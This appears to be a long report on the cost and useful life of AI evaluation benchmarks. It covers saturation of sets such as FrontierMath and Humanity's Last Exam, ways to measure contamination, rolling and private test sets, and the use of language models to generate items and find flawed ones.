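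Cost per month of useful life = (building cost + upkeep) / months from release until the scores stop being informative

How many months of use a set provides depends partly on how quickly it is built. Suppose models will be able to answer the questions in the $360,000 set from the worked example 12 months after the builder starts writing them. If the set takes six months to build, it has six months of use left and costs $60,000 per month of use. If it takes three months, it has nine months left and costs $40,000 per month. The builder could therefore pay 50% more for the faster schedule and still get the same cost per month as on the slower one.

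### The Leipzig scores from May to September

The Leipzig benchmark's loss of usefulness is unusually well documented, because Stump and colleagues tested models on its 100 questions at four points in 2026.

| Date | Models | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Not yet solved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 22 May | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 2 June | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
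| 28 September | 7, in nine configurations | 1 | 91 | 1 |

The middle rows overstate the models' accuracy, since a question counts as solved if any attempt was right. On single attempts, GPT-5.5 was right 52% of the time on 22 May, and GPT-5.5 Pro 79% of the time on 2 June. So most of the rise from 44 to 91 came within three weeks of the workshop, before the next generation of models existed. Stump and colleagues had switched to a version of GPT-5.5 that reasons for longer and let it search the web and run code.

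They had turned these tools off in the first round because models with code execution tried to solve questions by brute force and ran out of time. By September, code helped a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions with web search alone and 90 when it could also run code, although the second run used a higher effort setting. Without code, it often used up its whole budget on repeated searches, and it gave no answer to 16 questions. Perhaps half of the rise since May came from code and extra effort, and the rest from better models and web search.

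Contamination may also explain some of the rise in scores. The questions, though not the answers, have been public since June, and every model in the September round was released after that. Many questions also rely on results in their authors' recent papers, which future models will probably train on. Stump and colleagues expect scores to rise for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, so they treat the series of dated scores as their result, rather than the latest score.

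The set can no longer rank the best models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro both solved 91 questions in September, and three other configurations solved between 86 and 90. The set still separates weaker models, such as Claude Opus 5, which solved 75. If it stopped being useful for ranking the best models in September, after four and a half months, the estimated $84,000 of workshop time comes to about $19,000 per month of use.

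Whether a test set counts as saturated depends on the definition. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a set saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems reachable. They compare the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the standard error, then convert the result to an index from 0 to 1. By this measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

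That count is fairly uncertain, because their formula treats a set of 100 items as if it had only 10 (the square root), to stop very large sets from dominating. For Leipzig's top five configurations, this gives an index of 0.88, or "high" saturation. Counting all 100 questions gives 0.29, or "low". When Akhtar and colleagues counted every item in all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same band out of five, although the order from most to least saturated hardly changed.

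### How four other sets have lasted

| Set | Early score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (late 2023) | – | Saturated by winter 2025, in Greg Burnham's view |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Under 2% (first models tested) | 87.7% (GPT-5.5 Pro, corrected set) |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, corrected set) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2.7% (GPT-4o) | 40% (Gemini 3 Pro), or 48% after repairs |
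| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% (GPT-5) | 61.5% or 89.9%, depending on who ran the test |

The 13% on Tier 4 comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an early comparison of leading models, and the 98% comes from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. On 12 September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported that Astra had solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*).

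Top scores on SWE-Bench Pro have risen sharply since its release. Scale AI's paper *SWE-Bench Pro* reported that the best models scored about 23% on the new test set, when most top models were scoring over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. By December 2025 GPT-5.2 had reached 55.6%, according to the score tracker AI Stats. In November 2026 Morph, a company that sells coding tools, listed a top score of 61.5%, by Muse Spark 1.1, on Scale AI's own leaderboard, where every model runs in the same software. The highest score it listed among those that developers reported themselves was 89.9%, by Claude Opus 5.5.

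Neither score leaves much room for improvement. The engineers in OpenAI's audit judged only 66% of the tasks sound, so a model could score 61.5% by solving nearly all the sound ones and none of the broken ones. A model would have to pass about 175 tasks that the engineers marked as broken to score 89.9% on the same 731 tasks.

Humanity's Last Exam seems furthest from saturation. GPT-6 Astra ranks last on the exam in the tables OpenAI published with the model, although it solved almost everything in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Astra may be weak on the exam's more obscure facts, but a low score is hard to interpret because experts dispute 15.4% of the answers.

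### Whether effort buys a longer life

Burnham offers GPQA's two-year life as proof that effort pays.

The other sets don't fit this pattern well. FrontierMath also took a lot of expert work, yet models went from under 2% to 88% on Tiers 1–3 in about a year and a half. Humanity's Last Exam had only a brief review and doesn't yet look saturated. Akhtar and colleagues did find that expert-curated sets were less saturated than crowdsourced sets of similar age, but the crowdsourced sets were older overall, which makes a fair comparison hard.

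"Effort" can mean spending money on writing harder questions, keeping them secret or getting the answer key right, and these have different effects on how long the set stays useful.

#### Difficulty

Harder questions last longer, but the extra months can be very expensive. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the uncorrected Tiers 1–3 in March 2026, when errors limited a perfect model to about 57%. Those tiers were therefore nearly exhausted, and Tier 4 was exhausted by early September, about six months later. If Epoch AI paid the advertised $7,500 for each of Tier 4's 50 problems, each extra month cost $62,500, before travel and staff.

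Authors can also misjudge a problem's difficulty in ways that more funding wouldn't prevent. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed.

#### Secrecy

Keeping questions private makes a high score easier to believe, but there is little evidence that it delays saturation. OpenAI never had access to 20 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems. GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in two runs, and five of those eight were among the 20. If access made no difference, we would expect about three, so the model wasn't relying on leaked problems.

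Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private sets either, but only four of their 60 were private, too few to rule out a large effect. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) rates benchmarks by the precautions their makers took, and argues instead that every short-lived set it scored would last substantially longer with more confidentiality. It adds that the rating can't be tested against actual scores without more examples of long-lived sets. Secrecy probably helps with sets whose answers a model could memorise, but FrontierMath's history suggests that it can't do much once models can solve the problems.

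#### Correct keys

Correcting a test set's answer key makes its useful life look shorter. If evaluators call a set saturated when a model reaches 90%, a set with 15% wrong keys may never saturate, because even a perfect model would score 85%. Its makers could keep reporting a lower cost per month of use long after the set stopped distinguishing between the best models.

In October 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and found only one solved problem that no other run had solved. Much of this apparent limit on what the models could do came from errors in the answer keys. After the keys were corrected in June 2026, the test turned out to be nearly solved rather than half solved.

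Correct answer keys are still worth paying for, because they keep a set's scores meaningful until the set stops being useful. The corrected Tier 4 was useful for only about three months, but in that time its scores could distinguish a model that solved three quarters of the problems from one that solved nearly all of them.

#### What this means for GPQA

GPQA must have taken so long to saturate because its questions were difficult, and FrontierMath's were more difficult. GPQA's questions weren't secret, since anyone can download them. If its reviewers removed wrong answer keys, they raised models' scores, which would have made the set saturate sooner.

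GPQA's subject and release date probably explain more. It tests science rather than mathematics, and it was in use for some time before reasoning models arrived, when progress was slower. Burnham's claim is more convincing as a point about quality, because GPQA's scores were still informative after two years, which isn't true of every set that lasts that long.

### Measuring contamination with a twin

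A good way to measure contamination is to write a second set as similar as possible to the first and see whether models do worse on it. Scale AI did this for GSM8K, the school mathematics set. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the second set, GSM1k, which is now mainly of historical interest because its problems are too easy for current models.

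People wrote 2,108 problems for GSM1k without help from language models. Reviewers checked them, other people solved them blind, and 1,419 passed. A further audit and a step to match the size of GSM8K's answers cut the set to 1,205, or 57% of the original problems.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the two sets were alike. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two older models that the researchers considered free of GSM8K data did about equally well on both sets.

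Some newer models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size. Models with a bigger drop also tended to assign a higher probability to GSM8K's exact text, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. The leading models showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them in training. Part of their evidence is that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

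Later studies disagree about how much contamination remains. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a cheaper test that changes the numbers in GSM8K's questions. The small model Gemma 2 2B made 6% more logical errors on the altered questions, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B made about 1% more, and two models made fewer. *DCR* (2025) estimates contamination and adjusts scores for it, which lowers Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy to 38%.

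These results are hard to reconcile. If Qwen's score depended so much on memory, changing the numbers should have lowered it more. The 1% could understate the role of memory, because a model might remember a method and apply it to new numbers. But *DCR*'s figure comes from a formula, not from new questions, so it is weaker evidence than a drop in score on a twin.

Contamination can inflate scores more on harder questions, because a model gains little from having seen the answers to questions it could already solve. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, the American school competition, using human results to adjust for any change in difficulty. Many models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 edition than their 2025 scores and the human results predicted, and one did about 40% better. The gap was much smaller for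 HMMT, a less famous competition that developers are less likely to have included in training data.

### Private sets, competitions and rolling sets

A private set costs as much to write as a public one, and its makers have to run every test themselves. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't verify the results and that the makers can give some companies access and not others. The makers also usually have to send the questions to a company's servers to test its model. Zhang and colleagues thought companies seldom train on data sent this way, but still kept back a few finished problems in case GSM1k leaked.

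GSM1k's creators also promised to publish it in June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. A promise like this costs nothing and ensures that outsiders can eventually check the answers. People who build other private sets could easily do the same.

MathArena, a project based mainly at ETH Zurich, began by testing models on problems from mathematics competitions. This was cheaper than writing a new test set, because competitions produce new problems every year and their organisers pay to write and check them. Balunovic and colleagues ran the tests within hours or days of each competition, before developers could train on the problems. By 2025 they had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, for about $2,000 in model fees.

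New competition problems sometimes resemble older ones. Eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 had already appeared online in similar form. Each competition also has few problems, so one result has a wide margin of error. A bigger limitation is that organisers choose problems to be hard for students, and can't keep making them harder for models.

By mid-2025, models had solved all but four of 105 recent competition problems at least once, and Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* called such problems "very nearly saturated". One of the four, counting the triples of numbers that meet a condition on their cubes, is easy for anyone who can write a short program. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) lists MathArena's scores for September 2026, which include 100% on AIME 2026 for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both models came out after the competition, so they might have seen the problems, but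 GPT-5 had already scored 95% on AIME 2025.

MathArena has since retired all its competition sets and moved to rolling replacement. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes ArXivMath, which adds new questions each month based on recent research papers and drops them after three months. A language model finds suitable papers and drafts the questions, and a person reviews them. Humanity's Last Exam also has a rolling version, though its organisers started from an existing set.

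An ArXivMath edition takes about $100 in model fees and a day of review. If the reviewer's day is worth $800, the 57 questions in the August 2026 edition cost about $16 each, and the edition cost $300 per month of use. Leipzig's set cost about 60 times as much per month. Across 28 models, scores on ArXivMath and FrontierMath's Tier 4 had a correlation of 0.95, so the cheap questions measure much the same thing as some of the most expensive ever written. The two sets could still rank two leading models differently, because a high correlation is easier to reach when the models vary widely in ability.

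Models almost always do about equally well on editions from before and after their release, which suggests that the rolling method keeps contamination low. Its weakness is that it needs continued funding. MathArena skipped July 2026 because it couldn't afford to create and test that edition. Testing can cost more than writing. At Gemini 4 Argon's average of $11.49 per problem, one pass through 57 questions would cost about $655.

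Scores from different months are also hard to compare. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 64% in September to 46% in October, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell by only one point. Each edition has around 50 questions, so even an 18-point fall could be mostly luck.

| Remedy | Cost of questions | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Private set | Full price, $1,200 each in the worked example | Outsiders can't check it, and it still saturates |
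| New competition problems | Almost nothing | Few problems, now too easy for the best models |
| Rolling set from new papers | About $16 each for ArXivMath | Needs constant funding, and difficulty varies by month |

Rolling sets saturate too. MathArena made its questions harder in August 2026 by choosing more problems that had been open until a recent paper settled them, but GPT-6.1 Sol still scored 96.5% on that month's ArXivMath.

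Epoch AI's newest set, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, consists of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Because the problems are unsolved, there are no answers that could leak or be recorded wrongly, although somebody could still mistranslate a question into Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). The budget was $300 a problem, so testing one model can cost $20,400. The method works only where a computer can check whether an answer is correct.

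### Small trial sets

Akhtar and colleagues agree with Burnham that a saturated set can still be informative, as long as it is a valid test of the task. The Leipzig benchmark supports this view. Its makers needed only 100 questions to learn that the best models can now solve exercises built on published research.

Test builders could learn the same lesson with less work from a small trial batch, which Burnham recommends. He suggests spending half a day trying to get a model to do a task that somebody wants done today. If the model fails, the task is worth turning into a test. Adamczewski blames academia for the opposite habit, in which researchers work in private for months and then release a polished paper. He would prefer benchmarks to develop more like open-source software, with steady public improvements.

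Writing a few trial items first could save a lot of money. Suppose one project in three turns out to be too easy, and each finished set costs $360,000. Three projects then cost $1.08 million and produce two useful sets, or $540,000 each. If the builder first writes 20 trial items at $1,200 each and abandons the easy project then, the total falls to $744,000, or $372,000 per useful set. Twenty items are enough to show that a model can already do nearly everything the builder had planned to ask, though too few to rank models, since the margin of error at a score of 50% is ±22 points.

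## Using AI to write and check items

Builders could save a good deal of money by having language models do some of the writing and reviewing. A model can draft a question for a few cents, but checking whether the draft is good costs much more, and published prices often omit the cost of checking.

### A generation pipeline, step by step

FinInteract is a set of 173 financial questions, in English and Chinese, that each have more than one defensible answer. It tests whether a model asks what the user means before answering. Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *FinInteract*, describe a fairly typical pipeline with five steps:

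1. Source material: the pipeline starts with passages from company reports filed in the United States and China.
2. Drafting: GPT-5 reads a passage and writes a question, such as "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" It also writes two answers ($46.75 billion for the whole company in 2023, $62.87 billion for its apps segment) and a short context that settles which one the user wants.
3. Automatic checks: a program throws out malformed drafts.
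4. Trial solving: a model tries the question ten times without the context. If at least two tries give the intended reading and answer, the question isn't ambiguous enough and the pipeline rejects it.
5. Human check: two finance professionals check that the question is ambiguous, that the context settles it without giving the answer away, and that both answers are right.

Trial solving here uses a model to filter drafts, so it lets through drafts whose intended answer is wrong. People therefore still need to check the drafts that pass, although a program can look up many of the figures in official data.

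The pipeline's questions also lacked variety. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 separate instructions for five kinds of ambiguity so that it wouldn't keep writing the easiest kind. Even so, 157 of the 173 questions are mainly about two kinds (which part of the company is meant, and which accounting measure), and none are mainly about different versions of the same filing.

### What the published prices leave out

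*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) generates questions from any documents that a user supplies. Several models write questions about each passage and quote the words that support each answer. A program then removes near-duplicates and any questions whose quotations don't closely match the source. The software used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to imitate seven MMLU subjects, each in under five minutes and for under $2.

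That price covers only the fees for running the models. To measure quality, Shashidhar and colleagues had 20 trained annotators rate 2,000 questions written from other documents. Each question got three ratings, and about 85% of the questions were judged valid. At two minutes a rating and $25 an hour, this check would have cost $5,000, more than 300 times the fees for all seven subjects. The annotators judged whether a question was clear, sensible and answerable from its source, which isn't quite the same as checking that its answer key is correct.

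*MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) updates a multiple-choice test about pictures. For each new picture from the web, a model writes a question, an answer and a plan for finding the answer. Image tools, such as an object detector, carry out the plan and output their results as text. A second model, which never sees the picture, answers the question from that text, and the pipeline keeps the question only if the two answers agree. An update of about 5,900 questions costs about $30, or about half a cent per question.

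Reviewers checked three random samples, each covering 10% of the pictures, and found 96% of the answers correct, so an update probably contains about 230 wrong answers. Checking the roughly 1,770 sampled answers at one a minute would take 30 hours and cost about $740 at $25 an hour, or 25 times the reported price. The builder would have to pay for another check to learn the error rate of the next update.

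A human check can also reveal faults in a test's software. For *MIRROR* (2026), which tests how well models judge their own abilities, one author checked 420 items that models had written and verified, and disagreed with 42 of the automatic labels. Of these disagreements, 35 came from a single experiment and were all parsing errors, in which software had misread some text. The author disputed only seven of the 200 labels outside that experiment.

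### When a program can guarantee the key

For the ferry question, the answer with n cars and a ferry that holds c is 2⌈n/c⌉ − 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 40 cars and room for 9, that is 2 × 5 − 1 = 9. A program can use this formula to produce ten thousand versions with correct answer keys. But if the template doesn't say where the ferry starts, every version will have the same flaw.

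In A2RBench, the set of abstract puzzles that cost $0.016 each, a model invents a rule and writes it as a function f, plus a second function g that should undo it. A program checks that g(f(x)) = x for each input x and then uses f to compute the answers, so the answer key always follows from the rule. Because the rule must be reversible, this method can't produce puzzles with rules like "keep only the last digit", where 15 and 25 both become 5.

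Ma and colleagues say the result guarantees a unique solution, but that is only true for someone who already knows the rule. The solver sees only examples. If the one example is 2 → 4, the rule could be doubling, squaring or adding two, and the answer for 3 could be 6, 9 or 5. A doubling puzzle would still pass the program's check, because doubling 3 gives only one answer. Another model, GPT-5 Mini, judges whether the examples are sufficient. People scored 68.5% on a subset of the puzzles, which could mean that the puzzles are hard or that some are ambiguous.

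The price per puzzle also depends on whether similar puzzles are counted separately. The 1,054 items come from 72 rules, and 351 of the items are copies of others with the symbols replaced. If scores on items with the same rule had a correlation of 0.5, the set would give about as much information as 135 independent items, which would still cost only 12 cents each.

Programs can guarantee that an answer key is correct for calculations, puzzles with explicit rules, and proofs written in a language like Lean. An existing program can also supply the right outputs, as in MirrorCode. Even then, someone has to confirm that the question describes the problem the program solved.

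### Programming tasks from old conversations

Programming tasks fall somewhere in between, since a program can run the tests but can't tell whether they are fair. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, made the CropChat task set from records of programmers working with AI coding assistants. Models picked out 338 pieces of work, each with a single goal, and 242 of them (72%) became finished tasks.

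For each task, one model writes the description and several "mutants", copies of the original solution that each break one requirement. A second model writes the tests without seeing the mutants, and its tests must reject all of them. The first versions of the tests failed to reject 271 of 1,307 mutants. Another model then attempts the task from the description alone. If the tests pass a bad attempt or fail a good one, the second model must revise them.

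These checks and the resulting revisions used 69% of the pipeline's tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Each finished task took an average of 18 million tokens and 1.77 "active worker hours", where the workers are software processes running in parallel. The paper compares the 1.77 hours with the 40 hours that maintainers spent on each FrontierCode task, but those 40 hours were human labour.

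To see whether the revisions helped, Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra judge solutions to 30 tasks whose tests had changed. It considered 50 of one model's 87 solutions correct. The first tests rejected 34 of those 50, and the revised tests rejected 17. But the revised tests also accepted nine of the 37 solutions it considered wrong, up from three. The more lenient tests were better on balance because the first versions had been so strict.

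Balanced accuracy combines the two kinds of error by averaging the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Deciding by coin toss would score 50%. The revised tests scored 71% for this model, compared with 64% for SWE-Bench Pro's harvested tests and 76% for DeepSWE, where engineers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch. The hand-written tests were only a little better than the revised ones, and all three figures depend on Astra's judgement.

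Four engineers did review 28 tasks from a companion set, built from a company's private records. They had written the original code, and they accepted nearly everything they saw, including every task description they assessed. They didn't review the hidden tests, which were probably the weakest part.

### Whether generated items measure the same thing

If generated questions measure the same ability as expert-written ones, models should rank in roughly the same order on both. When ranked by average score, they often do. The YourBench imitation of MMLU ranked the models in exactly the same order as the original. For MMBench-Live, the rank correlation was 0.83 over six models, as would happen if one model moved two places. ArXivMath also correlates closely with FrontierMath's hardest tier.

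The agreement is much weaker before scores are averaged across subjects or tasks. When Shashidhar and colleagues compared scores for each model in each subject, the rank correlation was only 0.30. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 task by task. Some of this could be harmless, because if the generated anatomy questions happened to be harder than the generated astronomy ones, the correlation would fall even if models kept the same order within each subject. Still, YourBench is meant for people testing models on their own documents, often in a single field, and the perfect ranking appeared only after averaging over seven subjects.

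Generated sets may also favour the model that wrote them. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this mainly in machine translation. When each model both wrote the test and graded the answers, it ranked itself first. Both roles contributed to the bias. Asking for varied texts didn't remove it, because each model's texts still had a recognisable style. *Silencer* (2025) reports that models generally did better on their own tests, with an average bias of 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another.

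CropChat is a partial counterexample, because an OpenAI model wrote its tasks and tests, but Kimi K3, from a Chinese company, beat both of the OpenAI models tested. Tests that a computer runs are probably less prone to favouritism than a model's opinion of a translation. Using models from several companies to write the items should also help, though it adds to the fees.

The difficulty of generated items can also reflect the limits of the model that wrote them. In A2RBench, models did better on three-dimensional puzzles than on two-dimensional ones. Ma and colleagues say this is because the models that wrote the puzzles used simpler rules when they had to handle a third dimension. Models also solved 55% of the first group of "edge case" variants, nearly triple the baseline. Ma and colleagues think that structured inputs make the rule clearer, but an empty or repetitive input might be easy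 whatever the rule is.

### How many flaws models find

Models can re-solve every item in a set, which people usually can't afford to do. Having mathematicians solve all 350 original FrontierMath problems once would have cost $280,000, by the earlier estimate. Gemini 4 Argon averaged $11.49 a problem on ArXivMath, and at that rate a model could try all 350 for about $4,000.

Models can also check the parts of an item against each other, which is tedious for people. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives a model the task description, the reference solution, the marking program and the software set-up, and instructs it to look for contradictions. In a set of 102 scientific data tasks, the tool found 12 flaws that the set's makers later confirmed, although nine specialists had helped to check the tasks before release. One description named a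 different data file from the one the reference solution used. Another specified a chemical notation for drugs, while the marking program looked for their ordinary names.

A fairer test used 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had already re-checked, correcting 24 separate faults. Tu and colleagues ran five models over the tasks for $14.38 in total. Each model found between 8 and 13 of the 24 faults, and together they found 20. If their misses had been independent, they should have found about 23. With so few faults this is weak evidence, but it suggests that models tend to miss some of the same faults and that using several is still worthwhile.

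The models also raised many false alarms. Of their 383 findings, 272 didn't match the experts' corrections, and only 24 of those 272 looked like strong candidates for real faults. The 24 covered five distinct problems. One that the experts had missed was a reference solution that dropped two samples, which the question didn't mention. Sorting the 272 took less than an hour, or about 13 seconds each, so nobody can have examined them very closely.

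Truong and colleagues looked for flawed items in the pattern of models' right and wrong answers, without having a model read the questions. If a set measures one ability, models that do well overall should be more likely to get any given item right, so an item that the better models tend to fail is suspicious. On the set where the method worked best, out of nine, experts confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 most suspicious items. The method also found 16 bad GSM8K questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. It works better with models from many companies, because models with similar training tend to fail the same items. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

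OpenAI's o1 also reviewed 100 GSM8K questions directly, and 98% of its objections were correct. Nearly all the faults in that sample were grading errors, so this result doesn't show that o1 could find a wrong answer key in research mathematics.

#### When a model accepts a bad argument

Models have more trouble with long arguments. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, gave models proofs of competition problems that experts had already marked. Balanced accuracy ranged from 77% for a small open model to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sometimes a model repeated a faulty step and approved it. Other times it invented a missing part of the argument and accepted the proof as if the author had written that part. People can easily make both mistakes when reading a colleague's rationale.

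Stricter instructions help with this but cause more false alarms. Naik and colleagues found 12 sets of instructions that together let one model identify the errors in 137 of 140 faulty proofs. But some of these instructions, when used alone, made the model reject up to 37% of correct proofs.

How much false alarms matter depends on how many items are flawed. If a share e of items is flawed, and the checker flags a share d of the flawed items and a share f of the sound ones, the share of flags that are right is

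ed / (ed + (1 − e)f)

This table uses a checker that is right 88% of the time on both kinds of item.

| Items that are flawed | Items flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 13% |
| 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 40% | 42% | 83% |

The same checker would be very useful on the original FrontierMath, where about 40% of problems had errors. It would be less useful on MMLU, where at least 2% of answer keys were wrong, because a larger share of the items it flagged would be false alarms. Requiring several models to agree on the same alternative answer, as in the MMLU check with twelve models, reduces false alarms but misses more errors.

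#### Checkers that are also being tested

The model that checks a test set may also be one that the set later ranks. If it flags an answer key as wrong and a tired reviewer gives in, its own answer becomes the key and its score goes up. At Leipzig, authors replaced three keys with GPT-5.5 Pro's answers. They had good reason to, but readers comparing GPT-5.5 Pro with other models should know about the changes.

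Builders can reduce this risk by asking the model for an argument, having an expert check that argument, and not accepting a new key just because several models agree. Using a model to check a private set also exposes the questions to the model's developer, just as testing does.

### Models flag, people decide

Models are therefore most useful for choosing what people should look at. In the worked example, people write 600 drafts at $400 each and review them at $200 each, and half pass. Suppose a model first screens the drafts at 30 cents each, flagging 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. An expert then spends ten minutes on each of the 300 flagged drafts, for $5,000 in total, and rejects the 240 bad ones. That leaves 360 drafts that need a full review.

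The last two rows of the table assume that a model writes the drafts for $1 each and that half of them are still good enough.

| Who writes | Who reviews | Writing | Reviewing | Cost per released item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | $240,000 | $120,000 | $1,200 |
| People | Models, then people | $240,000 | $77,000 | $1,057 |
| Models | People | $600 | $120,000 | $402 |
| Models | Models, then people | $600 | $77,000 | $259 |

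Screening cuts reviewing costs by 36% but total costs by only 12%, because writing costs twice as much as reviewing. Having models write the drafts saves far more, provided enough of the drafts are good. If people review every draft, using models is cheaper only when at least about one in six drafts passes. The pass rate could well be lower than that for very hard questions, given Burnham's doubts about AI-written problems.

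Screening saves a larger share of the cost when the items already exist. Having experts solve 300 items blind, at $400 each, would cost $120,000. If 10% of the items are flawed, the checker in the earlier table would flag about 59 of the 300, and experts could solve those for $23,500. The checker would miss about four flawed items.

The builder wouldn't know about those four without checking some of the items the model passed. Solving a random 60 of them would cost another $24,000. If all 60 were sound, the builder could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unflagged items were flawed. Even with this sample, the audit would cost 60% less than solving everything. OpenAI did not report checking such a sample of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that its filter passed.
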